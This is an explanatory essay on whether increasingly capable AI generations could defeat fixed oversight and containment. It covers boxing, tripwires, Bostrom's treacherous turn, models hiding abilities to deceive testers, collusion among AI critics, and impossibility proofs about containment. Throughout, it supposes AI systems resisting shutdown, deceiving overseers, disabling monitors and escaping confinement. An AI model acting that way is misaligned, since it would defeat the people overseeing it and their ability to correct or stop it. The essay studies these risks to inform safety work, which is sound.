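# Whether successive generations of advanced AI could outpace fixed oversight and containment

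## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly replace their systems with more capable ones, and they surround each system with safeguards such as filters, human reviewers, monitoring programs and isolated computers. An old argument in AI safety holds that if the systems keep improving and the safeguards do not, some system will eventually be able to get past them.

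In a simple case, a company builds a program that reads everything its AI model writes and halts the model when the text looks dangerous. Engineers spend some weeks trying to get harmful work past the program, fail, and put it into service. The company then releases three better models, one after another, while the program keeps running with the same rules and the same two people reading its alerts. The engineers tested it against a model that nobody uses any more, so their result may be poor evidence about the current one.

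A *generation* is a new AI system, or family of systems, clearly more capable than the one before it, so a minor update does not count. *Oversight* means people or trusted machines, such as the monitoring program and its two readers, checking what an AI does and being able to correct or stop it. It fails when the checker misses or misjudges something. *Containment* means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, such as by running it on a computer with no network connection. It fails when the AI reaches something outside those limits.

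A *fixed scheme* is oversight or containment whose design and resources do not change as the AI systems under it improve. A company that keeps its monitoring rules but doubles the number of reviewers with every new model is not running a fixed scheme, and neither is one that keeps replacing its AI monitor with a newer one.

An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Much of the older writing is about superintelligence, but the argument depends on the *capability gap*, meaning how far the overseen system exceeds its overseer in ability. This gap can be wide even without superintelligence, such as when a crude monitor oversees a middling AI.

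### Three strengths of the claim

People who repeat the argument can mean quite different things by it. Three versions are worth keeping apart:

- **The weak claim:** some fixed schemes will fail as AI improves.
- **The middle claim:** every fixed scheme will fail eventually.
- **The strong claim:** no scheme can work, even one that its designers keep updating.

The strong claim entails the middle claim, which entails the weak one, but the weaker claims do not entail the stronger ones. If an improved model defeats even one safeguard, the weak claim is true. More such cases would not establish the middle claim, because it covers every fixed scheme, including those that nobody has built yet. The middle claim could be true and the strong claim false if designers can replace each safeguard before it fails.

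The middle claim also needs to be more precise before it is worth debating. It should cover only safeguards that let people get useful work out of the system, because a computer sealed in a vault, with output that nobody ever looks at, might well contain any AI but would be useless. The claim also assumes that AI keeps improving. If progress levelled off next year, a safeguard good enough for next year's models might stay good enough for as long as anyone ran them. Finally, "eventually" sets no date, so failure after two generations and after two hundred would both count, though only failure after two would be much reason to hurry.

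Each version of the claim calls for a different response from developers. If only the weak claim holds, they need better tests to tell sound schemes from unsound ones. If the middle claim holds, they need to replace safeguards as ability rises, and the hard part is having the replacements ready in time. If the strong claim holds, no adequate replacements exist, so developers would have to stop before building the dangerous generation, or build systems whose aims give them no reason to defeat a safeguard. The sections below test each version separately and examine an impossibility proof that some computer scientists have offered.

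### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long and eventually to take control. He pointed his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, the society in that book had banned most mechanical inventions and destroyed every machine of the previous 300 years.

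Turing also considered a milder outcome. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of his remarks from the same year, in which Turing imagined that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". An off-switch is about the simplest fixed scheme for controlling a machine. Turing said that even if it worked, people "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", but he did not argue there that it would stop working. He expected machines to surpass people in ability and then take control, but he did not explain how they would get from one to the other while people could still turn them off.

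The idea of successive generations of machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He wrote this before anyone had said much about containing them.

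The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now in general use for a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. This would make oversight difficult, because people would be checking machines built on principles they had not devised.

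Good also thought the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence would be small. He reasoned that a machine with only ordinary human intellect would be a waste of money, but that if engineers could build one, doubling the budget would probably get them an ultraintelligent one. If he was right, overseers would get little practice on systems at their own level.

He still favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building one early. He suggested that it might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value that one estimate had put on the economist J. M. Keynes, though he conceded that the value could be negative. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

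Under this condition, the method of control would come from the machine itself, so Good did not have a fixed scheme in mind. That would solve the problem of overseers who cannot keep up, but the machine would have to be docile before anyone had the method for keeping it so.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, classified computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive, and suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. This is an early example of numbering future generations, as forecasters now do. Good had also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

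Good barely discussed whether people could lock such a machine up. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed the question directly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". The engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but held that people could confine them physically or bind them with rules, examine their results, and use those results safely. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical".

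Vinge's case against physical confinement is a thought experiment. A person is locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside and masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking would pass in about two and a half minutes for the masters, and if the masters slept for eight hours, the prisoner would have about nine centuries to think.

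Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman". He considered a "strongly superhuman" mind a different and more serious matter because speed alone does not produce depth. He doubted, for example, that a dog could reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years. The house example involves only the weaker form, but its conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the prisoner wants to leave, that the masters keep taking its advice, and that the house has a way out that a clever enough occupant could find. Vinge offered no evidence for any of these assumptions.

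He also doubted that rules built into the machine's mind would work. Rules strict enough to be safe, he thought, would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition between people would then favour the more dangerous product. He made a similar argument about prohibition. Even if every government feared the technology, each advance offered such a great economic and military advantage that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. Turing and Good had left out the possibility that a safeguard's owners, or their rivals, might abandon it because it put them at too great a disadvantage, even if no machine had defeated it.

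Vinge also saw no reason why minds greater than human, once they were driving progress, would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If he was right, people would have less time to redesign a safeguard with each generation, so updated safeguards could fail as well as fixed ones. This moves from the middle claim towards the strong one. Vinge was less certain that superhuman machines would arrive than his tone suggests. He allowed that they might never do so, for instance if computer hardware stopped improving, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered raising the overseers' abilities by linking people more closely with computers. He had hoped this would prove clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options.

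The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these scattered remarks into a classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main forms of capability control. "Boxing" restricts contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. "Stunting" limits its abilities or its information, and "tripwires" are hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Most of these methods have drawbacks. A boxed AI has to interact with the world somehow to be useful, and an AI stunted enough to be safe may not be very useful.

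Bostrom also rejected the most natural way to build trust in a system, which is to watch how it behaves and give it more freedom as its record improves. A misaligned system with enough foresight would have reason to behave well while it was weak, so the good record that the company with the monitoring program relies on would not show that its system is safe. He concluded that capability control is a temporary and auxiliary measure. It can protect a project during development and give developers more time, but it cannot replace giving the system the right aims.

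The guide also argues, along Vinge's lines, that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could meanwhile overtake the controlled one. Its author wonders whether this is too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

*Superintelligence 13* quotes two sceptics who disagreed, in different ways, with how Bostrom posed the problem. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had neglected the basics of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is Turing's switch on a larger scale, and it contradicts the middle claim because it is a fixed scheme that is supposed to hold. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected people to keep reprogramming any AI whose decisions they disliked. His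 view is compatible with every particular safeguard going out of date, and requires only that the strong claim be false.

### The premises

None of these writers sets out the argument for the middle claim step by step, but their texts contain its parts. The argument concludes that any fixed scheme under which people get useful work from AI will fail at some generation. This conclusion depends on the first five premises below, and the strong claim also depends on the sixth.

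1. AI keeps improving from one generation to the next, well past the ability of the people and machines that check it.
2. The scheme stays as it is, so the capability gap keeps growing.
3. Once the gap is large enough, an AI can defeat any fixed safeguard that still lets useful work out.
4. At least one AI beyond that point is misaligned in a way that gives it reason to defeat the safeguard.
5. People go on building and running new generations up to that point and past it, whether from competition or because they do not notice where it lies.
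6. Improvements to safeguards come too late, or help too little, to make up for the growing gap, even when earlier generations of AI assist in designing them.

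## What must be true for a stronger AI to defeat a fixed safeguard?

Two of the six premises above each combine several claims. One is that a large enough capability gap lets an AI defeat any useful safeguard, and the other is that some AI beyond that point would have reason to. These claims can be separated into five conditions: the AI has a motive to get past the safeguard, its extra intelligence helps it do so, some channel to the outside world stays open, tests on earlier generations give developers no adequate warning, and nobody can undo the failure afterwards. If any of the first three is false, the safeguard holds against a deliberate attempt. The other two determine whether developers would see a failure coming and whether they would get another try.

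### A motive

An AI can have a reason to defeat a safeguard even if it has no malice or survival instinct. If its goal is to move a ball to the top of a hill, the ball is less likely to get there if somebody switches the AI off or changes its goal, so a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent both. Bostrom calls staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources convergent instrumental goals, because they help with almost any other aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add that useful systems come with this disposition, because customers will pay for a system that can get round the obstacles that keep arising in long projects, and a safeguard can be one of those obstacles.

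In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that a system can reliably bring about a result without pursuing it by every available means. She describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a machine that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She thinks buyers will want something in between, because a system that pushes too hard towards a slightly wrong goal makes trouble for its owner long before it threatens the world. Goals can also be short-term. A player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources for better chess later. Seizing control also takes a lot of effort, so it may not be the best way to reach a goal. Grace guesses, for example, that taking over the universe isn't the best way for her to find good romance.

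That last point is somewhat weaker here, because Grace is answering the argument that AI will take over the world, and getting past a safeguard is much easier. An AI that would never think it worthwhile to seize a country might still think it worthwhile to disable a monitor that keeps interrupting its work, and a short-term goal could be enough of a motive. Her point about what buyers want is stronger, but it is a prediction about the typical system, and one exception among all the generations that people build would be enough to make the middle claim true.

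Some failures require no motive on the AI's part. A reviewer who cannot follow a design will miss honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones. The motive can also come from people. Drexler (2019) warns in *Reframing Superintelligence* that, without constraints on the technology as a whole, bad actors will be able to build radically unsafe systems. He gives this warning even though he doubts most stories of runaway machines, noting that a translation system can know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

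### Room for intelligence to help

A child can memorise perfect play at noughts and crosses, which guarantees at least a draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat that child. Grace uses the game to illustrate what she calls headroom, the room for improvement above human level. She finds little headroom in tasks that people already perform about as well as anyone could, such as solving a Rubik's cube, or where they already get most of the value, such as designing forks. Some hard tasks also have little headroom. For example, an AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic.

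Some safeguards are like noughts and crosses, where extra skill soon stops helping. An unplugged cable is no easier for a smarter AI to use. Drexler makes a similar point about operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security, since a valid proof holds against strong programs as well as weak ones. A reviewer who reads an AI's explanation and decides whether to believe it is much more vulnerable to a stronger AI. Deceiving people is a competitive task, as is finding flaws in complicated software, and Grace counts such tasks among those with plenty of room for better performance.

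Real schemes mix the two. A proof covers only the properties its authors wrote down, on hardware that behaves as they assumed, and people still have to decide what to do with the output. Grace also specifies that nobody can improve on the best players *within the rules*. A machine with a reason to beat the child could look for a way to win that the rules do not cover.

The best argument for the premise is probably that the designers have to think of every gap, while the AI has to find only one. In a complicated safeguard, somebody has very likely overlooked something. The argument is much weaker against a simple safeguard, which may have no gaps, so it supports the weak claim better than the middle one.

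### A channel to the outside

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested building early AI systems inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything inside from acting on the outside, and studying them there before deciding whether to let them out. He called the perfect version of this a leakproof singularity and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and what they see can affect what they do. Information leaking in is also a risk, because an AI that has read human writing can model the people watching it and behave in ways that lead them to release it. Chalmers thought a system far beyond human ability would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

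He still recommended the method for early systems. He expected it to give people at least some initial time to study them, and he noted that people could slow the simulation down if they disliked what they saw. Four years later, Bostrom similarly concluded that isolation gives people time but cannot be a permanent solution.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI with some output has enough to defeat the safeguard. A useful system must produce some output, but its designers can choose how much. Suppose an isolated AI may only answer yes or no to 100 questions chosen by its overseers. Its total output is 100 bits, about as much as twelve typed characters, which leaves little room for persuasion. It could still do harm by lying if people acted on an answer they could not check. The larger problem is that an AI limited to yes or no cannot write a program or explain a drug design.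 Its owners will be tempted to allow more output, and each increase gives a misaligned system more opportunity to do harm.

Competition may lead developers to give advanced AI wide channels to the outside world. Drexler, who once hoped to confine superhuman machines, now regards the lone machine in a box as an idealisation. He expects many groups to do AI research with many systems, and finds it hard to imagine one box holding more AI capability than the world outside. If he is right, most advanced AI will have wide channels from the start, but a system that escaped would also face other systems that were collectively more capable.

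### Warnings from weaker generations

A safeguard may fail without first showing strain, even if developers test each generation before they rely on it, because a misaligned AI may cooperate until it is strong enough to succeed without cooperating. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*. He imagines an industry in which early systems cause accidents through stupidity and each smarter generation causes fewer, so developers conclude that smarter systems are safer. That pattern holds until some generation is clever enough to bide its time, after which greater intelligence makes systems more dangerous.

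Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers usually get complicated machines to work by letting them fail and fixing the faults, but they cannot do this with an AI that can overpower them. They can learn only from systems too weak to kill them, and then have one chance to apply the lessons to a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky gives a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Experience with weaker systems reveals twelve of them, and clever people foresee another six, which leaves six for which nobody has prepared. He thinks it makes little difference whether the change takes a day or a decade.

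Other safety researchers accept that there is a leap but dispute how far it is. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that developers can learn from experiments and failures before it. Every test differs from the situation it stands in for, but carmakers can crash a few cars and trust the results for the rest because the differences between them hardly affect what happens in a collision. Counting differences, as Yudkowsky does, therefore settles little unless we know which ones matter. The difference that plainly could matter is that, outside tests, the stronger AI has a real chance of success. A system would change its behaviour at that point if it had been waiting for such a chance, but would otherwise have no such reason to.

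Drexler argues from the history of engineering that large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and he expects that the developers of advanced AI will likewise have been surprised by several earlier generations of systems. But an AI, unlike an aircraft, could hide its faults, so his reply to Bostrom works only if some generation tries to deceive its developers before it can do so well. That is plausible if ability grows in small steps, and testers have already caught some models attempting deception while they were still bad at it.

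It is less plausible if a single generation can skip the clumsy stage. Grace notes that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, which would have given overseers about forty years of practice. Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them in about two years.

### A failure that nobody can undo

Most safeguards fail in ways that people survive and repair. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests may be good enough if the one it misses does modest damage and its owners can fix the flaw the same day. If one failure could give an AI lasting control, the same filter would be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a misaligned superintelligence would cause such a failure. They expect it to hide its abilities until it could win, and compare the contest to a chess game between a person and Stockfish,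 a program far stronger than any human player, which we can expect to win even though we can't predict its moves.

Drexler disputes that great ability leads to victory. Bostrom uses *superpower* to mean a strategic skill in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can hold the same superpower at once. Drexler points out that an AI could therefore be enormously capable by present standards and hold no superpower, if the rest of the world had comparable systems.

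He proposes using those systems to prepare defences before any misaligned superintelligence appears. AI teams would play attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers. The world would then build the winning defences, with resources to spare, and monitor the physical capabilities of anyone it had reason to distrust.

Drexler's plan works only if the defenders have superhuman AI before the dangerous agent exists, they can trust that AI, and governments agree to extensive surveillance. He offers the plan as a sketch and admits that it raises more questions than he can explore.

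Grace gives a less ambitious reason to doubt that one failure would be final. Whether a set of AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own aims. She thinks systems equivalent to slightly more than one John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, probably could not take over, while systems equivalent to a million human civilisations probably could. If the total grew slowly between those levels, people would have long experience of small attempts to seize power before they faced a large one.

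### Can equally capable systems check one another?

Drexler's proposal for oversight removes the capability gap by having superintelligent systems check one another when no person can. He answers the usual objection, that these systems would conspire against their overseers, by arguing that conspiracies are fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Developers can create the opposite conditions by putting a question to several systems with different training and having others look for faults in the answers. If developers also tell each system only what its task requires and give it no memory of earlier rounds, one honest critic is enough to spoil a deception.

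How well this works depends on how different the critics are. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that none exposes it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always behave alike, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with one critic. Copies of a misaligned model might also share a goal, in which case none would gain by exposing the others. Companies have a financial reason to use copies, because training a leading model costs far more than running it again. Drexler responds that varied systems also give better results, so developers have a reason to pay for variety.

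Even with varied critics, somebody has to judge between them. When two superhuman systems disagree about a design, a person may be unable to tell which is right. Researchers have begun to measure this difficulty in experiments with weaker judges. Drexler's checkers also improve along with the systems they check, so his scheme is not fixed. If it works, the strong claim is false, but the middle claim is unaffected.

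### Power, tools and ordinary engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate gives too much weight to relative intelligence. They describe the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human jobs.

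On this view, control depends on how much power an AI has, and people owe their own power far more to tools than to raw intelligence. Organisations can limit an AI's power with methods that engineers already use elsewhere, including audits, fail-safes that halt a process when something goes wrong, and the rule of *least privilege*, which gives each component only the access its job requires.

Grace reaches a similar view by comparing people with one another. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge that millions of other people have worked out and passed on. Among people alive now, an IQ of 130 is associated with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra earnings, an advantage that hardly amounts to domination. An AI that had no property or legal rights and that most people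 distrusted would lack much of what makes a person powerful. Overseers also have AI tools, so the relevant gap is between the AI and a person with the best tools available.

Critics dispute both the conclusion and the reasoning behind it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control is enough to manage the risk even if nobody succeeds in giving AI the right aims. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

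Engineers mostly design fail-safes for parts that wear out or break by accident, whereas a stronger AI could search for the conditions under which a safeguard fails. Least privilege, which limits an AI to the access its job requires, largely avoids this problem because the AI cannot use access it does not have, however clever it is. But somebody has to decide what the job requires. An AI that does more of a company's work needs more of its passwords, money and machinery, and an owner who wants the work done will be inclined to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations can keep power over AI, but it is much less certain that they will do so under competition.

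The two also want society to be able to absorb failures that engineering does not prevent. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they would protect democratic institutions, build technical and policy capacity for defence, and favour measures that help whatever course AI takes. These steps could make some otherwise irreversible failures reversible, though they would do less against an AI that had already taken control of the institutions.

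Grace recognises a limit to her comparison between people. She says that greater intelligence will match a whole society's output only if it comes at the scale of a society, but developers can run many copies of an AI at high speed. A nation of scientists who worked 10,000 times as fast as people would do nearly two centuries of thinking every week. Her point about tools is also of limited help to oversight, because she expects people with tools to keep up best on large, one-off decisions and to fall behind on quick, frequent ones, and monitoring a fast AI requires many of these quick decisions.

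Grace's broadest objection is that the same reasoning would condemn corporations. They pursue goals that match nobody's values exactly, they can do things far beyond any individual, and they seek power, yet people keep them more or less in check. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can resign or testify, and that no corporation can copy itself overnight. Grace responds that the argument about AI should then include these differences among its premises, which seems fair. But the comparison offers little support for relying on a fixed safeguard, because legislatures and courts keep changing the rules that corporations have to follow.

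### What each version of the claim needs

Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares, but mostly about the strong claim. They expect people to keep improving their safeguards, and their arguments don't depend on a fixed safeguard lasting. Headroom is the most direct challenge to the middle claim, because a safeguard could hold against every later generation if intelligence doesn't help to defeat it.

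| Condition | Weak claim: some fixed schemes fail | Middle claim: every useful fixed scheme fails | Strong claim: even updated schemes fail | Can a designer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has a motive | Needed for a deliberate escape; oversight can also fail through honest error | Needed in at least one AI strong enough to defeat the scheme, unless error or human misuse is enough | Needed however developers train the AI, with the same exceptions | Partly, through training and shorter tasks, but the result is hard to verify |
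| Extra intelligence helps | Against at least one safeguard | Against every useful fixed safeguard | Against every safeguard, including checks by equally capable AI | Often, by relying on simple barriers and proofs more than on human judgement |
| A channel stays open | In at least one scheme | In every useful scheme, and wide enough to exploit | The same, after every redesign | The width, but not the existence |
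| Tests give no adequate warning | Not needed | Not needed if competition keeps people building anyway | Needed, unless developers have no better safeguard to switch to | Partly, with smaller steps between generations and tests closer to real use |
| Nobody can undo the failure | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless every repair fails as well | Partly, but much depends on defences in the rest of the world |

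## Is there a proof that no safeguard can contain every AI?

A proof of the middle claim would remove the need to argue about how much intelligence helps an AI defeat a safeguard. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offered a proof of a claim that sounds even stronger, that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute. The six researchers had posted the same proof in a 2016 preprint with the same title, but it drew wide press attention only after a journal published it. The Max Planck Society, whose Berlin institute employed two of the researchers, announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

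The proof is valid, but what it proves is much narrower than that headline.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to tell, from a description of any program and its input, whether the program will finish. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states that stops after a number of steps that has more than 36,000 digits.

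Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop for ever. This is called the halting problem. Suppose a predictor were always right. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops for ever". Either prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to AI. Given any program meant to certify AI models as safe, the paper describes a model that runs the certifier on its own code and misbehaves if the certifier approves it.

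Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* when no single program can answer every case correctly in finite time. Individual cases may still be solvable. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge worked out which five-state machines ever stop when started with a blank memory, and proved that none of the ones that stop runs for more than 47,176,870 steps.

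### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, which they call Harm, that takes any program and its input and determines whether running it will harm people. They show that no such procedure exists:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
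2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction and is harmless.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

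The argument extends from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run and has at least one harmful action available to it.

Ordinary containment tries to make the second half of that assumption false. A computer with no harmful action available is harmless whatever program it runs, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. The proof instead concerns a filter that lets a dangerous machine act freely except when it is about to do harm. Computability theory does not answer whether a useful AI must have some open channel to the world.

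### Particular systems, cautious checkers and time limits

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have verified much larger programs.

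Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in this way. CSER answers that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without ever running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons, which makes them partly predictable. I think CSER has the stronger argument about the theorem, though it concedes that advanced AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

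A checker can also avoid having to solve the halting problem by running only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting everything else. The contradiction arises only because the definition of containable requires a checker to both block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious checker will reject some harmless programs, which may be a serious drawback if they include most useful AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly added in the journal version that practical checkers will, at best, have a small but positive error rate, but all of those errors could be false alarms.

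Time limits are another way around the problem. If a program must stop within a known number of steps, a checker can in principle run it to the limit in a sealed simulation and look at the result. Melo and colleagues note that a standard neural network always finishes its calculation, because it has a fixed number of layers. Developers remove that guarantee when they put the network in a loop to build an AI agent, but they can restore it by adding a counter that forces the loop to stop. Even then, checking every possible input is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. At the usual 8 bits per character, a 100-character message takes up 800 bits, so there are more than 10^240 possible messages.

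They think a filter is more practical. A judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Safety then depends on the judge, and they say the main difficulty is writing a good one. A cleverer AI could defeat such a filter, but only if the judge was poorly written.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues also overreached in citing Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of the halting result, to argue that nobody may be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. The theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year to answer would have impressed few people. Containment may also depend on how a program works. Two programs can give identical outputs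 while one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it.

Fox's objection works better for intelligence than for containment. The main proof about harm works directly from the halting problem and does not need Rice's theorem. A version of HaltHarm that leaked a secret when T finished would probably show that Fox's kind of containment is undecidable too, provided that running T did not itself leak anything. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, but the evidence offered is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out, and these experiments did not test what a program can decide.

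### Where are the generations?

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and a programmer in the 1950s could have written it. The theorem therefore applies equally to every generation of AI and gives no reason to expect later ones to be harder to contain. It also covers every possible checking program, including improved ones, so if it showed that real safeguards must fail, it would establish the strong claim. But it would then also show that the safeguards on ordinary software must fail. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that we use smartphones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence will carry over to superintelligence. They may be right, but the reasons would have to come from outside the theorem.

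*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats a self-modifying AI as a sequence of programs in which a fixed rule turns each program into the next. If the rule can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next step will preserve safety. Certifying one version as safe therefore does not automatically certify the next.

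This is a fair warning to anyone who runs a new model based on tests of the old one. But the proof does not depend on the programs becoming more capable, and would hold even if each were less capable than the last. Gumbau Mezquita also makes several concessions. A checker can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, though it might take impractically long. The theorem does not apply if developers permit only a small set of changes. And the result shows only that no general method can certify in advance that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe.

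The same paper proves that any checker that examines finitely many behaviours, and passes a system when all of them are good, can be wrong at every stage. The proof describes a sequence of programs that behave well wherever the checker looks and badly elsewhere. Such a sequence exists for any checker of this type, but the proof does not show that one is likely to occur. A misaligned AI might make it likely if it were intelligent enough to work out which behaviours the checker examines.

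*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) interprets these results more cautiously, despite its title. It cites a theorem by Agarwal (2026) that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems able to run any program. But it acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and concludes only that a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use has poor prospects, which seems about right.

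### Yampolskiy's broader case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses arguments from several fields, rather than a single theorem, to make the case that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He notes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but that nobody has shown this for controlling superintelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier cases.

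Even if the hardest case is unsolvable, easier ones may still be solvable, and Yampolskiy himself calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. If his argument is right, control becomes impossible somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence, but the argument does not show where. It would not cover developers who stopped short of that point or refused to let a system rewrite itself.

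Yampolskiy's paper quotes a good objection from Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic about AI. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that one can't see any way to do something. Yampolskiy aims for proof, but the lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't prove that control is impossible.

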